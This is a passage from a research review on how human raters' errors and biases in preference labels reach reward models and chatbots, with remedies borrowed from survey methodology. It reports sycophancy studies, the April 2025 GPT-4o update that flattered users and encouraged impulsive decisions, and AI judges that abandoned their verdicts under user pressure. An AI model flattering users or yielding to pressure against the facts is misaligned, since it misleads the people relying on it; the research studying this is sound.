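Harvey and colleagues trace labelling problems to five sources, which call for different remedies. Suppose raters judge whether chatbot replies to medical questions are helpful. A rater who skips the last paragraph of a reply makes an error, and more training or feedback may help. If the instructions never define "helpful", the problem is ambiguity, and the developer should rewrite them. If the user's question refers to a photograph that the raters can't see, the task is impossible, and only better data will fix it. If the answer depends on how much bluntness a patient should have to tolerate, the problem is subjectivity. If the wrong people do the rating, such as students standing in for patients, the problem is identity.

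All five can produce the same pattern of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving raters a "cannot be labelled" option to separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. This option is easy to add and directly addresses the problem. They also suggest repeating items to separate ambiguity from subjectivity, but the case for this is weaker because an experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues failed to show that repetition separates them.

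The same five sources can also be present when raters agree. If every student assumes that patients want blunt answers, the labels will match and still misrepresent patients. The variance formula counts this shared mistake in the item part. Suppose two replies both deserve a score of 50, but all raters add 20 points to the longer one. The scores are then 50 and 70, and the formula counts the gap as a real difference between the replies. A stronger shared bias makes the item part larger, so agreement rises as the labels get worse.

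Efforts to raise agreement can also make the labels less useful. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees worked on a project to find gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. The team labeled longer passages to improve agreement. As a result, a remark that lawyers made three times in one exchange counted only once, even though the interviewee thought repetition made such remarks more harmful.

### Which accounts disagreement can separate

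Competing accounts of rater behavior predict different amounts of agreement between raters, but most predict that a rater who sees the same screen again will give much the same answer.

| Account | Agreement between raters | Same rater, same screen again |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | Low if tastes differ | Mostly the same answer |
| Non-attitudes | Low | Changes about as often as coin tosses would |
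| Constructed preferences | High if the screen brings the same considerations to mind | Mostly the same answer |
| Habit | High if raters learned the same habit | Mostly the same answer |
| Anchoring | High if raters saw the same suggestion | Mostly the same answer |
| Conformity | High | Mostly the same answer while the pressure lasts |
| Social practice | High among raters with the same training | Mostly the same answer |

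We can't confidently tell these explanations apart from a single round of labels. Raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because they have no real opinion (non-attitudes), and they may agree because they share a preference or a bias. Differences between groups may reflect different values or training from different managers.

A second round of rating can distinguish firm opinions from answers that change at random, which is enough to resolve the example of A and B. It works less well for weak preferences, because they also produce changing answers. To tell the other explanations apart, researchers have to change something between rounds, such as the wording of the item or the role they assign to the rater.

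## How raters' biases reach the trained model

A bias in raters' labels affects a chatbot's answers only if the reward model learns it and training against the reward model's scores then turns it into behaviour. Some errors shrink during this process and others grow, depending mainly on whether they skew the labels in a consistent direction.

### What random errors do to the scores

If raters would choose reply A over reply B 90% of the time, but random errors reverse 20% of the labels, A wins 74% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and its lead in log-odds falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. A still ranks first. In every pair, the reply raters prefer stays ahead as long as random errors reverse fewer than half of the labels.

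| True rate for A | True lead | Rate after errors | Lead after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |

Developers can compensate for smaller leads by reducing the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If every lead halved, halving the penalty would produce exactly the same trained model. The adjustment would not be exact here, because random errors shrink large leads by a bigger factor than small ones. The main problem is that developers need more data. With 20% of labels reversed, they need about 2.8 times as many labels to be equally sure which of two closely matched replies is ahead.

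### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Besides the choice blindness experiment, Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 161,000 training comparisons. Wu randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping about 16% of them halved the smaller model's average margin, which is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. For the larger model, it took about 33%.

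Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks as the rater did, fell only slightly. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy check would not detect serious corruption.

The arithmetic above suggests a less alarming interpretation. A reward model that fits its labels well should lose half its margin by the time 25% of them are reversed, or about 19% for pairs with a true rate of 90%. The smaller model lost roughly as much margin as a model that learned correctly would, and the larger one lost less. Accuracy barely changed because most pairs were still ranked the same way.

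With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. The small loss of accuracy implies that the clean model was right on only about 54% of those pairs, so the changes were mostly in rankings that were close to guesses.

The correlation between a reply's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With half the labels swapped, length still partly predicted the order of the scores. Those labels contain no preference for long replies, so this ordering probably came from the network or the training procedure rather than from raters.

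Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The test used 200 prompts with up to 64 replies each, and the clean reward model graded every pick. Selection raised the grade by 0.335 when the clean model also picked the replies. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information about which reply is better.

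The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as N grew, which Wu finds worrying, but this would be expected even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of two. The clean model also graded its own choices, so the test does not show whether people would have noticed the difference. Wu did not train a language model against the corrupted scores.

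### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose that, without error or bias, raters would choose a reply that corrects the user over one that agrees with the user 60% of the time. If random errors reverse a fifth of the labels, raters still choose the correction in 56% of comparisons. If raters instead choose the agreeable reply in a fifth of comparisons regardless of merit, the correction's share falls to 48%, and the reward model learns to rank the agreeable reply higher. With the same bias but a true rate of 90%, raters would choose the correction 72% of the time. A shared bias therefore does the most harm when the replies are otherwise close.

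Another of Wu's experiments shows that the effect of wrong labels depends on which ones are wrong. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. This changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the labels on the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%, close to the 20% changed by swapping 30% at random.

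Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is probably incomplete, because a reversed label on a clear pair produces a large loss and should also strongly affect the scores. The test also introduces more error than ordinary uncertainty would, since Wu mislabeled every close pair, whereas an unsure rater picks the wrong reply about half the time. It better represents a bias that raters share and that decides the label when little else separates the replies.

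Training can enlarge even a small shared lead. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a lead in the reward model multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(lead/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty. With a β of 0.1, the lead of 0.12 from their example of strained raters raises the odds by a factor of 3.3, so a language model that wrote the two replies equally often before training would write the favoured one 77% of the time afterwards. A lead that reflects a real preference grows in the same way.

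### Length, lists and jargon

A reward model can also favour a feature that raters do not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this with length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite replies to 100 questions in two versions, one with more of the feature and one with less, changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models.

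The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Part of this conflict comes from noise in the human judgments, since 14% to 28% of individual votes went against the majority, depending on the feature.

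The reward models strongly favoured list formatting, choosing it 89.5% of the time, but so did people. The models also chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often on different pairs. They disagreed with the majority of people on about 41% of the flattery pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

To trace these tendencies, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one reply used a list, it was labelled the better reply 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

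The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate slight patterns in their training data. That is plausible, but a pattern in the labels may not come from rater bias. In ordinary data, the reply with more technical terms may also be better informed, and a rater may choose it for that reason. The reward model learns only that raters tend to choose replies with jargon. When replies were rewritten with roughly the same content, people mostly rejected the versions with more jargon.

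The reward models seem to have turned reasonable choices about length and jargon into a bias, but they may simply have learned that people like lists. The comparison is not exact, because the people who judged the rewrites did not produce the training labels, which came from several datasets.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) identified raters' preferences as one of the likeliest causes. It measured how well different features of a reply predicted the rater's choice in part of the HH-RLHF preference dataset. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

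Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified agreement from sycophancy in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

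The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable of two replies was chosen than the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

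Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these gaps are too small and uneven to support the idea that raters generally teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena's result is still concerning because its voters favoured agreement most where it was least appropriate. This result may be imprecise, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. The audit also did not adjust for other qualities, so some agreeable replies may have won because they were clearer or more complete.

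### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition under which training makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let "agree" be 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let r be the reward model's score. If training finds the best possible balance between score and drift, it reweights each reply the starting model could write by e^(r/β). The rate of agreement then changes as follows:

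change in rate of agreement = Cov(agree, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's replies. In words, training increases agreement exactly when endorsing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, every endorsing reply scores 0.4 higher than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.2, which raises the rate from 30% to 49%. If the starting model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 2.2%. A model that already gives the right answer almost every time is therefore fairly well protected from the raters' bias.

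When the drift penalty (β) is heavy, only average scores matter, and training increases agreement if endorsing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. With a lighter penalty, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while nine in ten endorsing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. With a β of 5, training reduces agreement because the endorsing replies have the lower average. With a β of 1, it increases agreement because the rare high-scoring endorsements get about 20 times the weight of the ordinary ones.

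The scores depend on the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices, endorsing replies get the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing an endorsing reply over a correcting one are positive on average. Endorsing replies can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. If raters choose an endorsing reply 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding, the average log-odds are about −0.09 and the corrections score higher on average. Where the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices imperfectly, the raters' bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

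Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistaken belief. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this idea, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

Researchers tested the role of reward model scores using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement with the user more common as N grew, and on the rest it made agreement less common.

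This confirms that a gap measured on one model's replies predicts how selection affects another model's replies. It does not show that raters caused the gap, because the researchers did not measure rater bias on these prompts. The reward models favoured the correction on most of the prompts.

### How much preference training adds

Sycophancy can also enter a model before any rater compares its replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, over the course of their training. After training on example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

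In one model, the largest increase on a test of agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later training stage that rewards answers a program can check. Even so, the preference data leaned toward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and in all three models the chosen replies activated it more, on average, than the rejected ones did.

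The study weakens the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in small models. Raters' biases could still have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to a full experiment, although the bias they studied came from an AI judge. They trained a small Llama model against scoring criteria that emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasise the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500.

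In the experiment, a bias in the scoring carried over into the model's behaviour and grew as training continued. The effect was modest even with values selected to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Replacing human raters with AI judges may still make the problem worse. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges chose the flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

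### The evidence from a deployed model

The closest public link between human feedback and a deployed chatbot's behaviour comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

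OpenAI's testing of the update had the same weakness. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and the company released it because of their reactions, even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures their approval will favour a flattering model.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a measurement of how strongly the thumbs ratings favoured agreement, or a comparison with the same update without them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and memory could increase agreement on its own. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any new training.

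A controlled comparison needs two models that differ only in the labels they were trained on. Kern and colleagues made such a comparison by training copies of BERT on labels collected with different screen layouts, but those models only classified tweets. A chatbot developer could train one copy of a model on all of its users' thumbs ratings and another on the same ratings without those that rewarded agreement with a false claim, then count how often each copy corrects users who are wrong.

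## Corrections made while collecting ratings

Developers can stop some biases from reaching a reward model by changing how they collect ratings. Survey researchers have spent decades learning to get useful answers from people who are tired, unsure or in a hurry. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that AI developers should borrow these researchers' methods. Most of the evidence they cite comes from surveys, and they call for experiments to test which methods also work for rating.

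### Wording and order

Testing the wording of questions is meant to prevent misunderstandings, such as a rater reading "helpful" as "emotionally supportive". Survey teams draft a question, check how people understand it and revise it, sometimes for months. They then try it on a small group and look at how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend language that a 13-year-old could follow, though they knew of no research on whether simpler wording improves labels. They also recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents seldom click on links to them. The rating screen for InstructGPT put extra information about three questions behind links or pop-ups.

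Giving each rater a separate random order takes almost no extra work and keeps the effects of earlier items from pushing all raters the same way. The main drawback is that developers who use active learning could no longer have an algorithm pick the next item according to what would most improve the model.

For pairs of replies, developers can go further and show each reply first to exactly half of the raters, which is called counterbalancing. Random placement achieves this only on average, and with ten raters it puts the same reply first at least seven times in about a third of cases. The benefit of counterbalancing is probably small for human raters, who seldom changed their verdict when *PARIKSHA* reversed the order of the replies.

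### A "no preference" option

A "no preference" option is meant to reduce non-attitudes, the answers raters give when they have no opinion. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies, and 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 have no opinion. If those 40 must pick one and do so at random, A gets about 65 labels. If they can declare a tie and the developer counts each tie as half a label for each reply, A gets 65. So when undecided raters would otherwise choose at random, the option does little more than remove some noise.

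Forcing raters to choose matters more when those without a preference fall back on the same cue. Suppose that 45 of 100 raters prefer reply A, 15 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If all 40 choose B because it is longer, A loses with 45 labels. If ties are allowed, the developer has to decide what they mean. Discarding them would raise A's share to 75%, but that figure would describe only the raters with a preference. Finding two replies equally good also differs from being unable to judge them, so the rating screen should offer these as separate answers.

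Survey researchers have long worried that a "don't know" option gives people an easy way to avoid answering. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a 2022 labelling experiment in which half of the raters had this option. Fewer than 3% of them chose it, and the distribution of labels did not change. In another study, raters could mark a label as uncertain, and they did so more often for some kinds of text. A model trained on the data also did poorly on those texts, so the marks were informative.

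The low uptake has two possible explanations. Raters may nearly always have an opinion, or those without one may not admit it.

### A first judgment before any suggestion

Raters work faster when they correct an AI's label than when they start from nothing, but they may miss its mistakes. Surveys have the same problem. When interviewers remind people of their answer from an earlier round, people tend to say it still applies.

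One remedy for this anchoring is to record the rater's own judgment before showing the suggestion. This loses most of the time that the suggestion would have saved. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, specialists who had first judged the images alone still leaned toward the AI's estimates later, so a first judgment probably does not remove the anchoring. But it gives the developer an answer that the suggestion could not have affected. The developer should use only these first answers to test the model that made the suggestions.

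### Hidden repeats

Companies often check raters by comparing a sample of their labels with an expert's. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works badly for preferences. Let η be the share of items that a rater judges carefully, with random choices on the rest. The expected share of matching labels is:

share of matches = (1 + c × η) / 2

The number c measures how much each check reveals. For an expert check on one pair, it depends on how often careful raters choose reply A (p) and how often the expert would (q):

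c = 4 × (p − 0.5) × (q − 0.5)

If both figures are 60%, c is only 0.04. A perfectly careful rater then matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater on three of four public datasets. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the rating.

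As an alternative to expert checks, Liu and colleagues suggest slipping some items in twice and counting how often the rater gives the same label. This is meant to catch inattention and random answers, and it needs no expert. It does require extra labels, and 100 repeats would add 10% to that rater's weekly work. For repeats, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is how often a careful rater changes the label. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, and repeats generally worked better than expert checks in simulations built on existing datasets.

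The advantage depends heavily on that expectation. Suppose a company wants to distinguish a rater who is careful on every item from one who is careful on 80%, with less than a 5% chance of error either way. If careful raters repeat themselves 99% of the time, as in one of the simulations, the company needs about 60 repeats. If they repeat themselves only 68% of the time, as people did after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the company needs about 1,900.

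Close pairs are the hardest to check. Showing raters the same pair twice works well if each rater has a firm preference. But if every rater has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, a careful rater repeats the earlier label only 52% of the time, which makes this check no better than the expert check.

Showing a rater the same pair twice also doesn't reveal consistent errors, such as always picking the longer reply. Swapping the positions of the two replies the second time would at least reveal a rater who always clicks the left one.

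### Paying for careful work

Paying raters for quality is meant to discourage low effort. Liu and colleagues compare two schemes in a mathematical model. In one, raters earn a bonus if they pass a set number of checks. In the other, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed.

Steady pay works better for the company than a single cut-off. Under a cut-off, a careful rater can lose the whole bonus through a little bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that. The company therefore earns less than it would if it could observe effort directly. As the number of checks grows from 100 to 400, this shortfall shrinks to about a quarter of its original size under steady pay, but only to about 44% under the cut-off. Earlier theory favoured cut-offs, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

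Liu and colleagues did not test either scheme on raters. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but that was a contest, unlike either scheme. The model also assumes that raters can pass more checks only by being more careful. But if a company pays for consistent answers, raters can earn more by adopting a simple rule, such as choosing the longer reply.

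Reminders may be a cheaper way to get raters to take more care. In one web survey that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite, messages asking people to slow down got them to do so without making them quit.

### Changing raters to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters fit the mathematical model of their preferences, whereas developers usually try to adjust the model instead. The researchers targeted a mismatch that arises because people comparing sequences of actions may judge each one by what it achieved or by how sensible its decisions were.

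Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts five moves away. On path 1, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, for a total of −2. On path 2, it drives three moves toward the destination, for a total of −3. Under the "points" rule (partial return), which most RLHF methods assume, path 1 is better. Under the "decisions" rule (regret), path 2 is better, because the vehicle can still finish with 45 points, compared with 40 after path 1.

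The researchers taught everyone the scoring system, then randomly assigned people to groups. In the first experiment, the screen displayed each path's points or its regret, without any instruction to use the number. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these measures and practised using it to choose between paths. In the third, the groups differed only in the question they were asked. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

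Two follow-ups tested the limits of these methods. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different game. In the other, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, and a third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider the expected outcome.

| What changed | Intended rule | People per group | Choices fit the rule better | Learned scores led to better behaviour |
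|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Points | 39 (control 42) | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Decisions | 43 (control 42) | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Decisions | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Points | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Question | Decisions | 9 | Not clearly | Yes |
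| Question, with tunnels | Expected outcome | 10 | Not clearly | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Decisions | 10 | Not clearly | Mixed |

Displaying the number had a clear effect, but a developer could not do this in practice, because anyone who already knew the correct scores would not need raters. Training also worked, but it required a long session. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The control group's choices also fitted the decisions rule fairly well to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

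Changing the question is easy, but the effects were small and hard to predict. The question about where to start moved choices significantly toward the decisions rule, though it was not meant to. The groups were also tiny. The statistical tests compare individual labels even though each person gave dozens of them, so the results are less certain than they appear.

### Measuring preferences or manufacturing them

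Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is true by design in their experiments, because the scoring system was the same for everyone and only the way people turned it into choices could differ. The researchers could also check the result, because they knew which behaviour earned the most points.

Chatbot developers have no such scoring system to check against. If a company trains raters to value caution, their labels may become more consistent because they now express their own views more clearly, or because they have adopted the company's. The company can't tell which from a better fit with the assumed model, because raters who obeyed an instruction to always choose the longer reply would also fit a Bradley–Terry model extremely well.

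Still, ratings aren't neutral just because raters weren't told how to judge. People who were asked "Which path do you prefer?" also applied a rule, but not the one most RLHF methods assume. Telling raters which aspect to judge can therefore make the labels easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate answers to different questions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket is still a poor decision, and a model learns more from both judgments than from either one alone.

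A developer could test rater training by fine-tuning one model on labels from trained raters and another on labels from untrained raters, then asking new people who had not received the training which model's behaviour they prefer. If they preferred the trained raters' model, the training would have helped those raters express something that other people also want. Otherwise, it would mainly have taught the raters a rule.

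### What raters believe the AI can do

A rater's choice may also depend on how capable they think the AI is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car drives well. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may choose the cliff road and so train the car to take a route where it will crash.

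To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers recruited 259 people online and analysed data from 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. Before the rating task, a third watched a simulated car drive well, a third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and left less room for error.

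People who had seen the crash made more cautious choices than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, in that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The crash may have made people more cautious by reminding them that driving is dangerous, rather than by lowering their opinion of this particular car, although they did rate its skills lower in their written comments.

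*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling raters about the AI's known limits or showing them its current behaviour from time to time. This takes little effort, but someone has to know the limits, and raters have to understand them. Accurate beliefs may not always help. In a simulation, the researchers trained an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff. When 30% or 50% of its moves were random, the agent did better if the simulated rater knew about the random moves than if the rater assumed perfect control. When 10% were random, it did better if the rater wrongly assumed perfect control.

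### Checking labels with tools

Curation means checking, correcting or discarding labels after the first round. It targets careless mistakes and labels from raters who lacked the knowledge to judge. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people and AI models together reduced a pool of 40 million preference pairs to 26 million. The resulting reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, beat earlier open models nearly ten times their size.

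The researchers measured how much each step changed the reward model's average score on public tests, which started at 71.0. Checking by AI models alone added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. AI checking worked better when the models saw similar examples that people had already checked, which added 0.9 points.

In a separate comparison, human checks improved the score by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two replies, and by 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on the type of task and what a good reply should contain. The gain was 3.2 points when raters also followed a strict protocol, using a search engine to check facts and an AI assistant that ran code. The same raters labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points anyway, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance, but the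 3.2-point gain is too large to be.

More data was no substitute for checking. Training on another 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

Much of the benefit probably came from getting facts and code right rather than from learning what people like. But raters who read the same AI-written notes may all follow the same mistaken hint, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues did not test for this kind of anchoring. In the later, automatic stage, a pair passed without further checks if the current reward model agreed with its label. Where people's tastes differ, this filter favours the view the model has already learned, so minority preferences are more likely to face another check and disappear.

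Curation may reduce how much style sways a model's choices. On a test in which the better reply has the less attractive style, the best of the models trained on the 26 million pairs was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for an earlier model with 70 billion parameters. But the smallest model trained on the same pairs was right only 54.8% of the time, so curation did not keep style from swaying its choices.

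### Weighting raters to match a population

Raters may differ from the people who will use the AI. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that 22% of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi. Such differences matter if the traits that lead people to become raters also affect their labels. For instance, someone who cycles to work may be more eager to label photographs of cars blocking bike lanes, and quicker to see a violation.

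Pollsters correct for this by weighting, and Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the same method to training data:

weight of a group = its share of the population / its share of the raters

Suppose the population contains equal numbers of strict and lenient people, but two thirds of the raters are lenient. Lenient raters get a weight of 0.75 and strict raters 1.5. Since only the ratio matters, the developer can count each lenient label once and each strict label twice. If 40% of lenient raters and 70% of strict raters prefer a cautious reply, weighting raises the overall preference for that reply from 50% to 55%.

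To test the method, Eckman and colleagues simulated strict and lenient raters for 3,000 real tweets and trained a language model on the labels. With too many lenient raters, the model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive became less accurate, and the error grew with the gap between strict and lenient raters. Weighting removed nearly all of this added error. It barely changed how often the model chose the right yes-or-no label, because a shift of a few percentage points seldom moves a tweet across the 50% line. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, weighting did not help overall, though it showed signs of helping with disputed tweets.

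Weighting requires no new labels, but it does require information about the raters, which raises privacy concerns, and some crowd workers give false answers about themselves. The simulation made the task easy because the researchers knew exactly which raters were strict. Real developers would usually have data on raters' age, sex and education instead, and Hu and Collier found that recorded traits explain little of the variation in ratings. Weighting also cannot correct a bias that all groups share. If every group prefers longer replies to the same degree, changing the mix of groups leaves that preference in place.

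### Deliberation before rating

Several researchers hope raters would give more stable answers if they thought for longer. Wu suggests, but did not test, having raters write down their criteria before they choose, so that they are less likely to construct preferences from whatever stands out on the screen. The closest measurement is the gain of 1.1 points when the Skywork raters saw criteria for each item, but an AI model supplied those criteria, so the raters did not have to work them out.

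Deliberation would be slower and could introduce its own bias. Raters who have to state their criteria may give too much weight to qualities that are easy to name, such as accuracy and length, and too little to tone. Group discussion adds the risk of conformity.

A trial would need three groups of raters: one that chooses at once, one that first writes down criteria, and one that waits just as long without writing. All three would judge the same pairs again a week later, with the order of the replies reversed and some of the wording changed. If writing criteria helps raters form a real preference, the second group should change its answers least. The third group would show how much of the benefit comes from spending more time.

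### AI judges as substitutes

Replacing people with AI judges eliminates some distortions. A developer can start the judge afresh for every comparison, so fatigue and earlier items can't affect its verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders costs only a fraction of a cent more. But all copies of a judge share its biases, so averaging a thousand verdicts does not remove them. AI judges also have a stronger preference than people do for the first reply and for flattery.

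Social pressure can also sway models that compare replies. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, all since superseded by newer models. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and explained its choices. In one condition, the next message calmly stated that the model had chosen the other reply. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

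In another condition, the message stated the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The models could see their earlier answers, so forgetting does not explain this. A judge usually gives one verdict and receives no objections, so this weakness matters mainly when judges debate one another or reply to a user.

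Some models relied on their own written reasons to detect the calm false statement. When the models had recorded only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the statement significantly more often. Six models still detected it almost every time. Developers who use a judge over several turns should therefore keep its reasons in the record.

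Newer research suggests that conformity in AI models depends on how the task is described. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open models a text version of Asch's line experiment, in which five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer first. When the instructions described a routine group task, the models almost never followed the majority. When the instructions named the Asch experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave the wrong answer in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the right one, while the two Llama models still hardly ever conformed.

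The 83.3% therefore looks more like a model acting out a famous experiment than a general tendency to follow the crowd. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate for gpt-oss-120B was 39.2%. A single sentence telling the models to be warm and cooperative also affected how often they followed the majority. With that sentence and the experiment's name, the larger Llama model followed the majority 46.2% of the time on lines, but only 3.8% on symbols.

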